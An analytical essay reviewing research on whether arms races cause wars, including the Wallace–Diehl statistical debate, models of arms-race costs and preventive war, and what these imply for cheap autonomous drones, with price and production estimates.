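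Three of Diehl's 12 disputes led to war. If arms races made no difference, we would expect about two wars, and three or more would occur by chance about three times in ten.

Both results can come from much the same history. Suppose the great powers have 40 confrontations in a century, all but one of them between just two states. Eight follow a build-up on both sides. Of these, one becomes a general war between two alliances of four states each, another becomes a two-state war, and six end peacefully. Five more confrontations follow a steep build-up on one side only, and four of those become wars. The remaining 27 follow no build-up, and one of them becomes a war.

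| Way of counting | Wars after a race | Wars without a race |
|---|---|---|
| One entry per confrontation; both sides must be arming | 2 of 8 (25%) | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| One entry per pair of states; both sides must be arming | 17 of 23 (74%) | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| One entry per pair of states; a steep build-up on one side is enough | 21 of 28 (75%) | 1 of 27 (4%) |

The top row looks like Diehl's result and the bottom row like Wallace's. Splitting the general war into 16 pairs raises the percentage after a race, and the looser index then moves most of the other wars out of the right-hand column. The invented numbers probably exaggerate the index's effect, because Diehl's result hardly changed when he allowed for one-sided build-ups in his own data.

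Mike Horn's 1984 recount fell between Wallace's result and Diehl's. Like Diehl, he used Wallace's data, counted each dispute as a single case and required both sides to be arming. When he measured arms races over six years, as many as 9 of 15 (60%) ended in war. Over twelve years, 6 of 13 (46%) did. Even when the world wars are no longer counted many times, the figure can more than double depending on how a researcher defines fast growth.

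Morrow concluded from the recounts that disputes that follow arms races become wars more often than other disputes, but not overwhelmingly often. It would be hard to conclude more from so few cases. Three wars in 12 disputes is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Still, none of the recounts supports the proverb. Even in Diehl's, the one least favourable to Wallace, disputes after an arms race became wars nearly twice as often as the others.

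### How many races never reach a dispute?

These percentages don't measure how often arms races end in war, because Wallace looked for races only in the years before serious disputes and so missed any race that never led to one. If a hundred arms races led to only five serious disputes, and four of those became wars, his method would give a figure of 80%, although only 4% of the races ended in war.

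He tested a narrower claim, which Morrow calls the "tinderbox hypothesis": an arms race does not necessarily start a war, but it creates a situation in which a small spark can. The overall danger of arms races then also depends on whether they produce more sparks. Diehl and Jean Kingston found in 1987 that military build-ups made little difference to whether rival great powers initiated militarized disputes.

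If they were right, the danger of an arms race is mostly that disputes are more likely to end in war. Suppose Arvia and Belmar have two serious disputes in ten years, whether or not they are in an arms race. At Diehl's rates, the chance that at least one dispute becomes a war is about 25% without an arms race and 44% with one. So an arms race could make war considerably more likely, even though most arms races would still end without one.

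### Which races are dangerous?

Morrow accepted that some arms races end in war and others do not, and tried to explain the difference. He examined how the balance between the two sides shifts during a race, whereas Theresa Smith had examined whether the race would level off.

Suppose Arvia and Belmar both decide to double their forces from 100 units to 200, but Arvia takes two years and Belmar takes six. After two years, Arvia has 200 units and Belmar has 133. Arvia is then 50% stronger than Belmar, but it knows that the advantage will be gone in four years. If both had taken six years, neither would ever have been ahead. Morrow argues that temporary advantages like this give a government a motive to fight while it is ahead. In the terms used so far, this would be a preventive war.

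Governments differ in how they respond to such a chance. Morrow's argument implies that governments willing to take risks are more likely to start wars during arms races and, more surprisingly, that cautious governments are more likely to resist their threats. When he tested these conclusions against past cases, the evidence supported them "robustly but not strongly". A shifting balance may help to explain which races end in war, but many other factors matter too.

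Wallace's index cannot detect these shifts because it measures how fast both sides are growing, not which side is ahead. It would give the same score to two evenly matched states as to a pair in which one had just doubled its lead.

Europe in the 1930s fits Morrow's account fairly well. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes how Hitler hoped that Britain and France would not rearm while Germany did, so that he could fight his planned wars of expansion with military supremacy. Instead, they began to rearm in 1935 and 1936, seeking just enough strength to deter him and make him negotiate. By 1937 each side was building up its forces in response to the other. Germany was ahead, but its rivals were trying to catch up.

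### A larger count

By the mid-1990s the two camps measured arms races differently and used different lists of disputes, and it was hard to tell which difference mattered. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Susan Sample (1997) applied the measures devised by Diehl and Horn to several sets of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link between arming and war in every combination. Removing the contested pairs of states from the world wars changed the findings little, and not in the direction the critics had assumed.

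One of the tests applied Diehl's measure to 257 disputes between major states. Of the 53 that followed a build-up on both sides, 14 became wars (26%), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8%). If arming made no difference, about six of the 53 would be expected to become wars, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about three times in ten thousand.

Sample's 26% is almost the same as Diehl's 25%. The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because Sample had 53 disputes that followed a build-up and Diehl had 12, and partly because war was rarer among Sample's other disputes. Diehl's sample seems too small to show a moderate effect, so his result is weak evidence that arms races are harmless. Wallace's 82% has not held up in later studies.

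Sample also questioned what it means for a dispute to end peacefully. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir in Morocco, which alarmed France. The crisis passed without war, but France and Germany were fighting three years later. Sample looked further ahead and found that many of the disputes Wallace and Diehl had classed as arms races without escalation were between countries that were at war within five years.

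A longer window is reasonable if arming raises tension gradually. But it also leaves more time for some other cause to bring about a war, and it will include some wars that followed disputes without an arms race. The important figure is therefore the difference in how often war followed disputes with and without an arms race over the same five years, not the number of wars that followed races.

Newer data on confrontations between strategic rivals, which include many smaller states, show a similar pattern. Where both sides were already building up arms, 20 of 95 confrontations (21%) became wars, compared with 180 of the 2,229 others (8%). A war here means at least 1,000 deaths between the two states. The measure of build-ups is still provisional, and the data again divide large wars into pairs of states, so the old objection to Wallace still partly applies. But in three different collections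 of disputes, between a fifth and about a quarter of those that followed a mutual build-up became wars.

### Do arms races cause wars or announce them?

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that another count of arms races and wars would not settle the matter. They asked whether the link between the two is direct, indirect or spurious. Suppose Arvia builds new missiles and later fights a war with Belmar. The link is direct if the missiles frighten Belmar into attacking. It is indirect if, for example, the missiles help hardliners win power in Belmar and the hardliners later choose war. It is spurious if a quarrel over a border province causes both the missiles and the war, and the two countries would have fought even without the missiles.

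A spurious link between arming and war can look exactly like a real one. In an invented set of 300 disputes, 100 are between bitter enemies and 200 are between states with mild quarrels. Bitter disputes become wars 30% of the time and mild ones 5% of the time, and arming has no effect on either rate. But bitter enemies arm before 80 of their 100 disputes, while states with mild quarrels arm before 20 of their 200.

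The 100 disputes with a build-up then lead to 25 wars, 24 of them between bitter enemies, and the 200 without a build-up lead to 15. The war rates are 25% and 7.5%, almost exactly the gap in Sample's test, even though arming has no effect in this example. A better comparison would look only at bitter enemies. Those who arm go to war in 24 of 80 disputes and those who do not in 6 of 20, which is 30% in both cases.

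Countries that regard each other as long-standing enemies have reasons both to arm and to fight, so researchers need to ask whether rivals who race fight more than rivals who don't. This is why Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl turned to rivalry in 2011. In *Furthering the Investigation into the Effects of Arms Buildups* (1998), Sample agreed with much of the criticism and called it generally well reasoned. Sample's *Military buildups, war, and realpolitik* (1998) went beyond simple counts to a model that included build-ups, territory, the defence burden, the balance of power and nuclear weapons. Some of Sample's later findings suggest that nuclear weapons may make arms races less dangerous.

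A study that ignores rivalry may exaggerate the effect of an arms race, but one that compares only rivals may miss part of it. Suppose some bitter enemies started with a mild quarrel and became bitter because they watched each other arm. Their wars would then be partly the result of arming, but a study that compared them only with other bitter enemies would attribute those wars to the bitterness.

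John Vasquez, another political scientist, thinks that hostility and arming feed each other. In *The Steps to War* (1987), he combined earlier statistical findings into an account of how states of roughly equal strength come to fight. They build up their forces, form alliances and bargain harder, as realists recommend. Each step is meant to make the state safer but makes war more likely. Vasquez admitted that the account was an "artificial construct" assembled from existing evidence, so the same evidence could hardly be used to test it.

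*Assessing the Steps to War* (Senese and Vasquez, 2005) tested the steps-to-war explanation on data about militarized disputes. The explanation starts with a quarrel over territory and predicts that the probability of war rises step by step as the two states make alliances, get into repeated disputes and build up their forces against each other. An arms race is then one contributor among several, and its effect depends on what else is going on between the two states. They might race for years with little danger of war if no territory is at stake.

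In a later book, Paul Senese and Vasquez found that territorial claims make militarized disputes more common and more likely to lead to war within five years. But a territorial claim can also be a symptom of a coming war. A nationalist leader who already wants a war may revive an old claim as a pretext, and one who expects a war may use the claim to rally support at home. It is therefore hard to tell causes from symptoms in much of the steps-to-war research, not only in the part about arms.

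Governments also arm because they expect a war, as Gray pointed out. In Hitler's Germany the intention clearly came first, since he wanted supremacy in order to fight. Sample's *Anticipating War?* (2016) examines the historical record and finds that states do anticipate war, but it treats this as theoretically trivial, at least where the war grew out of a continuing territorial conflict. That is plausible, because two states that have quarrelled and armed for years will probably see the war coming by the end, though their foresight does not show that the earlier arming was harmless.

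The two explanations would be easier to separate if something unrelated to a quarrel stopped states from arming more often. If a banking crisis halted Arvia's build-up while its border dispute with Belmar continued, researchers could see whether war became less likely. But such cases are rare, and a banking crisis may affect the choice of war in other ways. Ending the race could also make war more likely. If Arvia has to stop arming while Belmar, which wants to attack, continues, Belmar may gain the advantage it needs.

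There is good evidence that arms races are a warning sign of war, but weaker evidence that they cause it. They probably have some effect, since arming can create fear and temporary advantages in many ways.

 

### How far this applies to autonomous weapons

Almost all of this evidence concerns great powers. Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, notes that virtually all earlier research on build-ups and escalation dealt with major states, and warns against assuming that they represent everyone else. Cheap autonomous weapons could matter most to the smaller states that they enable to compete. Such states can arm against each other and then fight. Ethiopia and Eritrea arguably began a mutual build-up in 1996 and were at war by 1998. But a dispute between two poor neighbours may escalate for quite different reasons from one between great powers, which usually have allies and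 distant interests, and often have nuclear weapons.

The number of wars is also small. Vasquez cites a count of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, and great powers fought each other in only a fraction of them. Researchers can divide these wars by century, type of rivalry or kind of weapon, but each division leaves fewer cases to compare. There have been no arms races between states armed mainly with autonomous weapons, and more careful statistics can't make up for that.

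Nearly all the studies measure arming by total military spending. That made some sense when a race in battleships or armies could take up a large part of the budget, but it works badly for cheap weapons. Suppose a country spends 5% of its military budget on drones and triples its drone spending in two years while the rest of the budget stays the same. Its total spending rises by only 10%, or just under 5% a year. That is well short of the 8.5% a year that Wilmes and van Waas required for an arms race in their simulation, even though the drone force may have become much larger.

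A study of total military spending could also make the opposite error. A government may raise its military budget to pay pensions, put down a rebellion or replace worn-out lorries, and the study could count the increase as one side of an arms race. Even detailed budgets do not record motives. Greece and Turkey have long armed against each other although both belong to NATO, and researchers still find it hard to decide which of their build-ups were arms races and which merely happened at the same time. Crescenzi and Diehl recommended relying less on military spending and including minor powers. Both changes would make the research more useful for judging cheap weapons.

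Timing may be the most serious difference. A battleship took years to build, so a naval race was visible for years before a crisis, and governments entered the crisis with roughly the ships they already had. Studies that average spending over several years suit races that slow. A factory that turns out drones in weeks could produce a large force between one annual budget and the next, and averaging would hide much of the surge.

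Faster production could also change the order of events. In Wallace's method, the arms race comes first, then the dispute, then perhaps the war. If Arvia and Belmar can each build ten thousand drones in three months, they may start arming only after a border clash, while their diplomats are still talking. An index that stops when the dispute begins would miss that race. Morrow's temporary advantages could then appear and disappear within a single crisis.

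## Can the cost of an arms race push a state to attack early?

Counting arms races and wars can show how often war follows an arms race, but not why a government would choose to fight. One possible reason is that a state in an arms race spends heavily every year, and a war might end the need to do so. Expense came up early in the debate over Richardson's equations, when the mathematician Henry Piaggio objected to Richardson that endless arming looked more like bankruptcy than war.

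Richardson answered that he knew of no state that an arms race had bankrupted. Long before the money ran out, he thought, threats on both sides would make relations so tense that people would feel relieved when war broke out. His answer concerns tension more than cost, and it doesn't indicate how much tension would be enough. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), a short article in Nature, he considered whether a race might instead end because one side gives in. Governments arm in peacetime partly to overawe their rivals, so he used a version of his equations with an added term for submission.

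### Huntington on cost and timing

In *Arms Races* (1958), the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington gave a fuller account of how expense might lead to war. The Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987. Huntington distinguished quantitative races, in which states build more of the weapons they already have, from qualitative races, in which they replace old kinds of weapons with new ones.

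A quantitative race takes a growing share of money and manpower away from civilian life. To win support for the sacrifice, governments stir up hostility towards the rival, which they can't easily calm. Eventually the burdens and tensions of racing seem worse than the losses and risks of war. A qualitative race needn't have this effect, because the main question is how quickly to replace old weapons, and the money saved on them can pay for new ones.

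Huntington's evidence comes mainly from the British navy. Its spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships. It fell again, from £35.5 million to £32.2 million, between 1903–04 and 1908–09, when Britain introduced the dreadnought, a new type of battleship. The later figures end, conveniently for his argument, before Britain overestimated German shipbuilding in 1909, panicked and ordered four extra dreadnoughts. Huntington also grants that a qualitative race becomes expensive when a state keeps its old weapons alongside the new, as an air force would if it bought thousands of drones and kept all its crewed aircraft.

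He concludes that war is more likely in the early phases of an arms race than in the later ones, though later writers sometimes credit him with the opposite view, that quantitative races become more dangerous the longer they last. He does write that a quantitative race that goes on long enough must reach a point where people in one country demand an end to it, by negotiation or by war.

Huntington thought that the cost of an arms race could lead to war, but he placed the greatest danger early in the race, when costs have had little time to mount. He reasoned that when one state starts to arm, its rival may attack before the balance changes. Or the rival may do nothing for years and then rearm in a panic, and then the first state may fight to keep its gains. Once both have been adding weapons regularly for some time, each knows roughly what to expect from the other.

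The history he lists fits this fairly well. Of the twelve races before the nuclear one, five ended in war after an average of just under five years, three ended in arms control after about eleven, and four petered out after an average of twenty. These averages prove little by themselves, since war cuts a race short. Stronger evidence is that none of the six races that lasted longer than seven years ended in war. But the five races that did ended in only two wars, the world wars, and he counts the Anglo-German naval race, one of the six long ones, as having "petered out" in 1912, two years before Britain and Germany fought.

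In one of the long races, between Argentina and Chile, expense clearly forced a decision. Both countries had neglected public works to buy guns and warships from Europe. In 1901 Chile's president told the American minister that the burden was more than the country could bear, and that it must either use its armaments or reduce them as far as its dignity and safety allowed. The following year the two governments limited their navies and sent their remaining border disputes to arbitration. The cost had made it intolerable to continue as they were, but it did not determine whether they would fight or make a deal.

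### When peace costs more than war

Most modern theory begins from the idea that war is wasteful. Baliga and Sjostrom quote Brito and Intriligator, who wrote in 1985 that both sides would usually be better off if the expected loser paid the expected winner and nobody fought. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) therefore asks what stops leaders from finding such a bargain, and gives essentially two answers. States may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, or they may be unable to make a believable promise to keep the bargain.

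Peace can be expensive too. Two rivals who divide a province peacefully may still need large armies to stop each other from seizing the rest. They must pay for those armies every year, while a decisive war might end the expense. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed that war can be rational in this situation even when both sides know everything relevant about each other. A settlement divides what is available today but gives up the chance of a lasting advantage, whose value can compound over the years.

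An example shows how this works. Arvia and Belmar share an income of 100 a year equally, and each spends m a year on arms to deter the other, so each has 50 − m left. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning everything, but the fighting permanently cuts the yearly income to 80. The loser gets nothing, and the winner has no rival left and stops arming. War is therefore worth half of 80, or 40 a year on average, and it pays when

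40 > 50 − m

that is, when m exceeds 10. At m = 12 the two countries together spend 24 a year on deterring each other, whereas war would destroy only 20 a year.

Real wars also have heavy immediate costs. Suppose each side loses a further 50, once, when the war breaks out. How much this matters depends on the discount factor δ, which is what a government would give today for 1 next year. An income of 1 a year for ever is then worth 1/(1 − δ) today, or 10 if δ is 0.9. War now pays when

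40/(1 − δ) − 50 > (50 − m)/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

m > 10 + 50(1 − δ)

The threshold is 15 when δ is 0.9 and 11 when δ is 0.98. The more patient government goes to war at a lower level of arms spending because it gives more weight to the future savings that offset the one-off loss. If war destroys only 10 a year, it is worth 45 a year on average, and every threshold falls by 5.

| Yearly income that war destroys | Threshold with no one-off cost | With a one-off cost of 50 and δ = 0.9 | With a one-off cost of 50 and δ = 0.98 |
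|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |

Even the lower thresholds are high compared with real military budgets. Spending 10 out of 50 means spending a fifth of a country's income. World military spending fell from 6.1% to 5.3% of world output during the 1970s, according to Canadian economist Green's 1983 article *Economics of the Arms Race*. If Arvia and Belmar each spent 5% of their income, m would be 2.5. War would then pay only if it permanently destroyed less than 5% of their joint income and had no one-off cost.

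The example also assumes that a government values a coin toss between 80 and nothing as highly as a certain 40. Few would, since "nothing" here means losing the country. If Arvia's leaders value 80 only twice as much as 20, the coin toss is worth the same to them as a certain 20, and the threshold rises from 10 to 30. The winner may also have to keep arming. If it must spend 12 a year to hold down the conquered country or guard against a third one, war is worth only 34 even under the original valuation, and the threshold is 16.

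Despite these objections, a state might still attack to escape the cost of an arms race, because governments may badly underestimate the cost of a war. Coe's *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012) argues that war sometimes leaves both sides better off than peace would have, and attributes the Iraq War of 2003 to the costs of arming. If the United States did invade to escape those costs, it made a poor bargain, because the occupation lasted for years and cost far more than American officials had predicted.

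### Paying for a safe level of arms

The example takes m as given, but a state's spending depends on how much it needs to deter an attack. Researchers have built several models to work out that amount. In Robert Powell's 1993 model, two states take turns dividing their resources between arms and consumption. Peace requires a level of arms high enough that neither state could gain by arming further and attacking, but low enough that both would rather pay for it than fight. If deterrence requires more arms than the states are willing to pay for, no such level exists and they go to war.

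In Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli's 2009 model, both states choose their arms at the same time, before deciding whether to attack. A state that has saved money on its army may therefore find that its rival has not. Arms last only one year in both models, so the models describe hiring soldiers better than stockpiling missiles.

In the model in Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), weapons accumulate. Each year, both states decide whether to build one more unit, see what the other has built, and then decide whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least a certain multiple of the defender's weapons. If it needs twice as many, both states stop at two units each, because a state that secretly built a third would have an advantage of only three to two. If it needs one and a half times as many, they stop at three each, and if it needs 1.1 times as many, at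 eleven. Each side must therefore build more weapons to be safe when it is easier to attack.

Weapons in Fearon's model cost nothing to keep, so peace costs little once the states reach the safe level, but the expense of reaching it can push them to attack early. In one example from a more realistic version, where the stronger side may still lose, each unit costs half a year's income and the winner gains 80% of the loser's income. Two unarmed states build three units each and then stop. If superior numbers count for more in battle, the safe level rises to six units, and the states prefer to fight at the outset.

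They attack so early because the expense comes at the beginning, and a state can avoid it only by fighting then. If the cost rises slowly, a state has no such reason to hurry. In the Arvia and Belmar example, if m starts at 4 and grows by 1 a year, with no one-off cost, neither side gains by attacking until m reaches 10, six years later. A government that dreads future arms spending can wait through the cheap years first, provided its chances in a war do not get worse in the meantime.

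### Why cheap autonomous weapons cut both ways

Cheaper weapons can move m in either direction, depending on how many more each side buys. Suppose each country spends 12 before the price falls. Its spending might then drop to 9, below the original threshold of 10, or rise to 18. (What has actually happened to prices and purchases is a separate question.)

Autonomous weapons may also change how much a war destroys. If machines mostly fight each other and destroy 10 a year instead of 20, the threshold falls to 5, and even the reduced arms bill of 9 is enough to make war worthwhile. If swarms of cheap drones wreck ports and power stations and destroy 40 a year, the threshold rises to 20, and an arms bill of 18 is not enough. So knowing that the weapons are cheap isn't enough to tell whether they make war more or less tempting.

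Fearon's model leads to much the same conclusion. Cheaper arms make it more tempting to build weapons in secret and attack, so both sides need more units to be safe, even though each unit costs less. The overall effect on the risk of war is unclear. Greater patience also has an unclear effect, because patient states care more about the peace they would eventually reach but must build more to get it. A lower cost of fighting, by contrast, clearly raises the risk.

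Fast production could matter more than price. In the version where an attacker needs one and a half times as many weapons as its rival, the safe level is three units each. If a factory can make five units before the rival notices, instead of one, the safe level rises to eleven. The price of a unit would then have to fall by almost three quarters to keep the total cost the same.

Drones that wear out quickly slow a build-up in Richardson's equations, but in these models constantly replacing them is an expense that winning a war might end. Fearon expects higher upkeep to lengthen the race if a safe level still exists, and to leave no safe level if upkeep is high enough. But victory may save the winner little where weapons are cheap, because the defeated population can rearm and third countries that could never afford an air force may be able to afford drones. The winner would then have to keep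 paying, as in the case where the threshold rose to 16.

### Drain or decline?

Governments that want to fight early often fear that they are growing weaker. Jack Levy analysed this preventive motive in a 1987 article on declining power and did not think it was enough to cause a war by itself. It differs from economic drain, because a state can decline while spending very little on its army, and two evenly matched states can both spend more than they can afford.

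Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, describe a leading explanation of war in which a large and rapid shift in power creates a commitment problem. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but its rival has no reason to believe the promise.

Arms spending can be much more dangerous when one state is in decline. Suppose Arvia and Belmar each spend 6 on arms, well below the threshold of 10. Each now has a 50% chance of winning a war, but in five years Belmar's chance will be 70%. Belmar would then expect 56 a year from war, so it would demand 62 to keep the peace, enough to leave it 56 after paying for its arms. Arvia would get the other 38 and have 32 left after paying for its own. If Arvia waits, it can expect 44 a year for five years and 32 a year after that. With δ at 0.9, this is worth about the same as a steady 37 a year, which is less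 than the 40 a year it expects from fighting now.

Without arms spending, Belmar would demand only 56, and Arvia would do better to wait. In this example, decline lowers the level of spending at which Arvia attacks from 10 to about 4. Belmar could prevent the war by giving Arvia a larger share during the first five years, but a rising state may see no reason to. Both sides' arms spending hurts Arvia, because Belmar must be compensated for forgoing a war that would have ended its own spending. Drain and decline are therefore hard to separate when a declining state attacks, even though either can occur without the other.

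### What the record shows

Most statistical studies of arms races and war have paid little attention to the defence burden, though Paul Diehl took it into account in 1985 and Sample's multivariate model did so in 1998. A heavy burden, like an arms race, may be a sign of a coming war rather than a cause. It may also make war less likely, because it is one reason governments stop racing. To isolate the burden's own effect, a study would need to compare states with similar quarrels and similar prospects of victory but different burdens.

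The Soviet Union's history counts against the claim that the cost of an arms race can push a state to attack early. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that the Soviet Union spent about 14% of its output on its military throughout the 1970s, according to Green. The American share fell from about 8% to 5% over the same decade. Other researchers put the Soviet figure lower, but still well above the American one. Some experts suspected that the United States was building up its forces partly to exhaust the Soviet economy. If heavy spending were enough to cause an early attack, the Soviets had more reason than the Americans to start a war, but the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without attacking the United States.

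Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation for why the Soviet Union did not attack, since a nuclear war would have destroyed far more than any arms race cost. The Soviet example therefore shows that a heavy economic burden is not enough to cause an attack, but it is weak evidence about two states whose drones could fight a limited war. Green concluded more generally that the economic effects of the arms race were too small to do more than slow it slightly. That counts against the bankruptcy theory and weakens the case that economic drain causes war.

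Germany in 1914 is the most famous case of a possible preventive war. After 1893 its leaders were so confident in their army that they turned from strengthening it to building a navy. In 1911, Huntington recounts, they suddenly realised that France and Russia were ahead on land and hurried to catch up. By 1914 the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wanted to fight before Russia finished rearming, which he expected within two or three years. Historians still disagree about whether such fears led Germany to seek a war or only made it more willing to risk one.

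Moltke was concerned about decline, and the evidence for drain is weaker. By most estimates, Germany was spending only about 4% of its national income on its forces. For Arvia and Belmar, a burden that small would justify war only if the war permanently destroyed less than 4% of their joint income. But few people in 1914 foresaw how destructive the war would be. According to an essay in The Wilson Quarterly, they generally expected a brief war, like the one between France and Prussia in 1870, and many considered war an acceptable way to settle disputes. Expense may also have mattered indirectly, because new taxes were politically difficult, which limited how long Germany could keep up with its rivals.

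The case also fits poorly with models in which each side knows the other's strength. In 1914 the Germans estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than theirs, and the French estimated that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs, so at least one estimate was badly wrong. Two governments that both believe they are behind may arm faster than they need to, and neither can calculate whether war would cost less than continuing the arms race.

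Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is a more plausible example of a war that waiting would have made impossible. Huntington considers it preventive "to a certain extent", because the Americans had begun building a two-ocean navy and Japan was bound to lose its superiority in the western Pacific. Japan could not match American shipyards, so a few more years of the arms race would have left it much further behind.

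Waiting hurt Japan mostly because the United States had cut off its oil in the summer of 1941 and the navy was using up its reserves. These models leave out embargoes, which can create the same urgency as an arms race without any increase in arms spending. Japan's leaders also did not expect victory to end their military burden. Their army had been fighting in China for four years, and they hoped at best for a negotiated peace with the Americans. Neither 1914 nor 1941 clearly supports the idea that a state will attack mainly to stop paying for arms. Decline explains both cases better, with expense as one reason the weaker side could not keep up.

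### Why not agree to spend less?

If peace has become too expensive, the rivals could agree to spend less on arms. When Arvia and Belmar each spend 12, they have 38 left, which is less than the 40 each would get from war. If both cut their spending to 5, they have 45 left, and peace is better than war. They only need to bring their spending below 10 each, which doesn't require complete trust or disarmament. They could even spend 2 each on inspectors and still have 43.

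Green uses a small table of security scores to explain why such agreements are difficult. If neither of two states increases its arms, each scores 1.0, and if both do, each scores 0.8. If only one does, it scores 1.2 and the other 0.7. Each state is better off arming whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither armed than if both did. Companies that fix prices have the same problem. Each can profit by secretly undercutting the others, so cartels tend to break down unless a court will enforce them. Green thought that lasting arms control would need something like an international police force, and admitted that this would be hard to achieve.

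Fearon disputes the usual answer, that rivals can enforce an agreement themselves by threatening to resume arming if the other cheats, because it assumes the victim will survive to retaliate. If Belmar secretly builds enough weapons to conquer Arvia, Arvia will never get the chance to punish it. States therefore cannot safely agree to reduce their arms below the level that protects them from such a surprise. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, likewise argue that one reason adversaries may fight for a lasting advantage is that they lack enforceable long-term contracts on arms.

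But this objection leaves room for some agreements. Fearon shows that if upkeep is expensive and the safe level falls from four weapons each to three, perhaps because one state has given up a territorial claim, neither state may dare to cut alone, though both would gain by cutting together. Better monitoring also lowers the safe level, because a state that would notice a secret build-up sooner needs fewer weapons in reserve. Inspectors would find it much harder to monitor drones in scattered warehouses, or a factory that could switch from civilian to military production in a few weeks, than to count battleships in a harbour.

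The burden of a race also helps produce an agreement only if both sides feel it. Huntington observes that Argentina and Chile were under similar strain when they made their agreement in 1902, though an earlier attempt in 1899 had broken down within two years over the border. When Russia proposed a freeze on military budgets in 1899 because its finances were in trouble, Germany refused. Its delegate told the conference that the German people were not "crushed beneath the weight of expenditures and taxes". A state that can afford to race may hope that its rival will give up, and the poorer state then has the most reason to consider fighting.

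Researchers also disagree about which weapons a treaty should limit. Huntington preferred limits on numbers because they push competition towards new technology, which he thought strained society less. He feared that banning a new weapon would start a more dangerous race in numbers. Green thought new technology was the greater danger, because it makes a rival's strength harder to judge and can suddenly change who is ahead. A ban on autonomous weapons that left remotely piloted drones unlimited would rely on Green being right. If Huntington was right, the two sides might buy more of the permitted drones and have to pay for pilots too.

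## How cheap are autonomous weapons, and are states racing to build them?

A computer that can pick a drone's target costs a few hundred dollars. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that investigators in Ukraine found this kind of computer, a civilian module made by the American chip company Nvidia, in the wreckage of Russian drones that had flown without pilots. Such a computer might nearly double the price of a small $500 attack drone, but it would add about 1% to the price of a $35,000 long-range drone.

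Autonomous weapons are therefore cheap mainly because drones are cheap. Nearly all the drones in today's wars still have human pilots or fly to fixed coordinates, so price and production figures mostly cover weapons that could become autonomous later.

### The price of one weapon

The prices below are rounded estimates from around 2025. The US government publishes what it pays for its weapons, but analysts have to estimate what Russian and Iranian ones cost.

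| Uncrewed weapon | Price | Weapon it replaces or destroys | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera | $500 | Russian T-90M tank | $4 million |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000–5,000 | Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptor missile | $4 million |
| Shahed-type long-range attack drone | $20,000–50,000 | Tomahawk cruise missile | $2 million |
| Uncrewed jet that flies alongside fighters | $25–30 million | F-35A fighter | $80 million or more |

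The weapons in each row are not equivalent. A Tomahawk carries several times as much explosive as a Shahed and flies much faster. The price gap is smallest for the jets, because an aircraft that has to keep up with a fighter needs long range and good sensors, and leaving out the cockpit saves only part of the cost.

Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs the Pentagon's main drone programme, complained in September 2026 that an enemy can attack a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). The ship costs 20,000 times as much as the drone, but that ratio exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because a single drone will probably not get through. A more useful comparison is between the cost of a successful attack and the cost of stopping one.

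Suppose the ship shoots down 99 of every 100 drones, using a $2 million missile each time. The attacker spends $10 million on drones to get one hit, and the defender spends $198 million on missiles, so the attacker is still ahead by about 20 to one. If the ship can do the same with $5,000 interceptors, the defender spends only about $500,000 and is ahead by about the same ratio. Neither comparison includes the damage from the one hit. Cheap drones favour the attacker only while the defender has no cheap way to shoot them down.

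Ukraine first used heavy machine guns, electronic jamming and missiles against Russia's Shahed drones, and in August 2025 it began to deploy interceptor drones with human pilots (Varenikova, 2026, *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*). By June 2026 its AI-driven systems had brought down dozens of Russian drones, which is still very few given that Russia has launched hundreds in a single night.

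### The cost of a force

Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, for roughly $2.6 billion. Vladimir Putin said Russia had made more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024. China publishes no figure for its military drones, but its factories dominate the civilian market and supply many parts for both Russian and Ukrainian drones. The United States makes far fewer drones. Its army secretary, Dan Driscoll, said in November 2025 that the army was buying about 50,000 a year and wanted at least a million within two or three years.

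Armies need so many attack drones because a successful strike destroys the drone and most strikes fail. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. One hit therefore takes 2.5 to 5 drones on average, which cost $1,250 to $2,500 at about $500 each. Even if destroying a tank takes ten hits, the drones cost at most $25,000.

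Autonomy might lower the failure rate, since an autonomous drone needs no radio link that an enemy could jam. If the computer doubles a drone's price, the cost per hit falls only if the share of hits more than doubles, for instance from 30% to over 60%. But an army may want the computer even if it saves no money, because drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, according to Kramer, and they take much longer to replace than drones.

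Long-range attacks use up drones quickly too. Arhirova and Hatton (2026) reported in *The Moscow region is hit by almost 800 drones* that Ukraine fired almost 800 drones at Russia in August 2026, two days after a similar salvo. If each drone cost $50,000, the two salvos together cost about as much as one F-35. Firing one such salvo every two days would cost over $7 billion a year.

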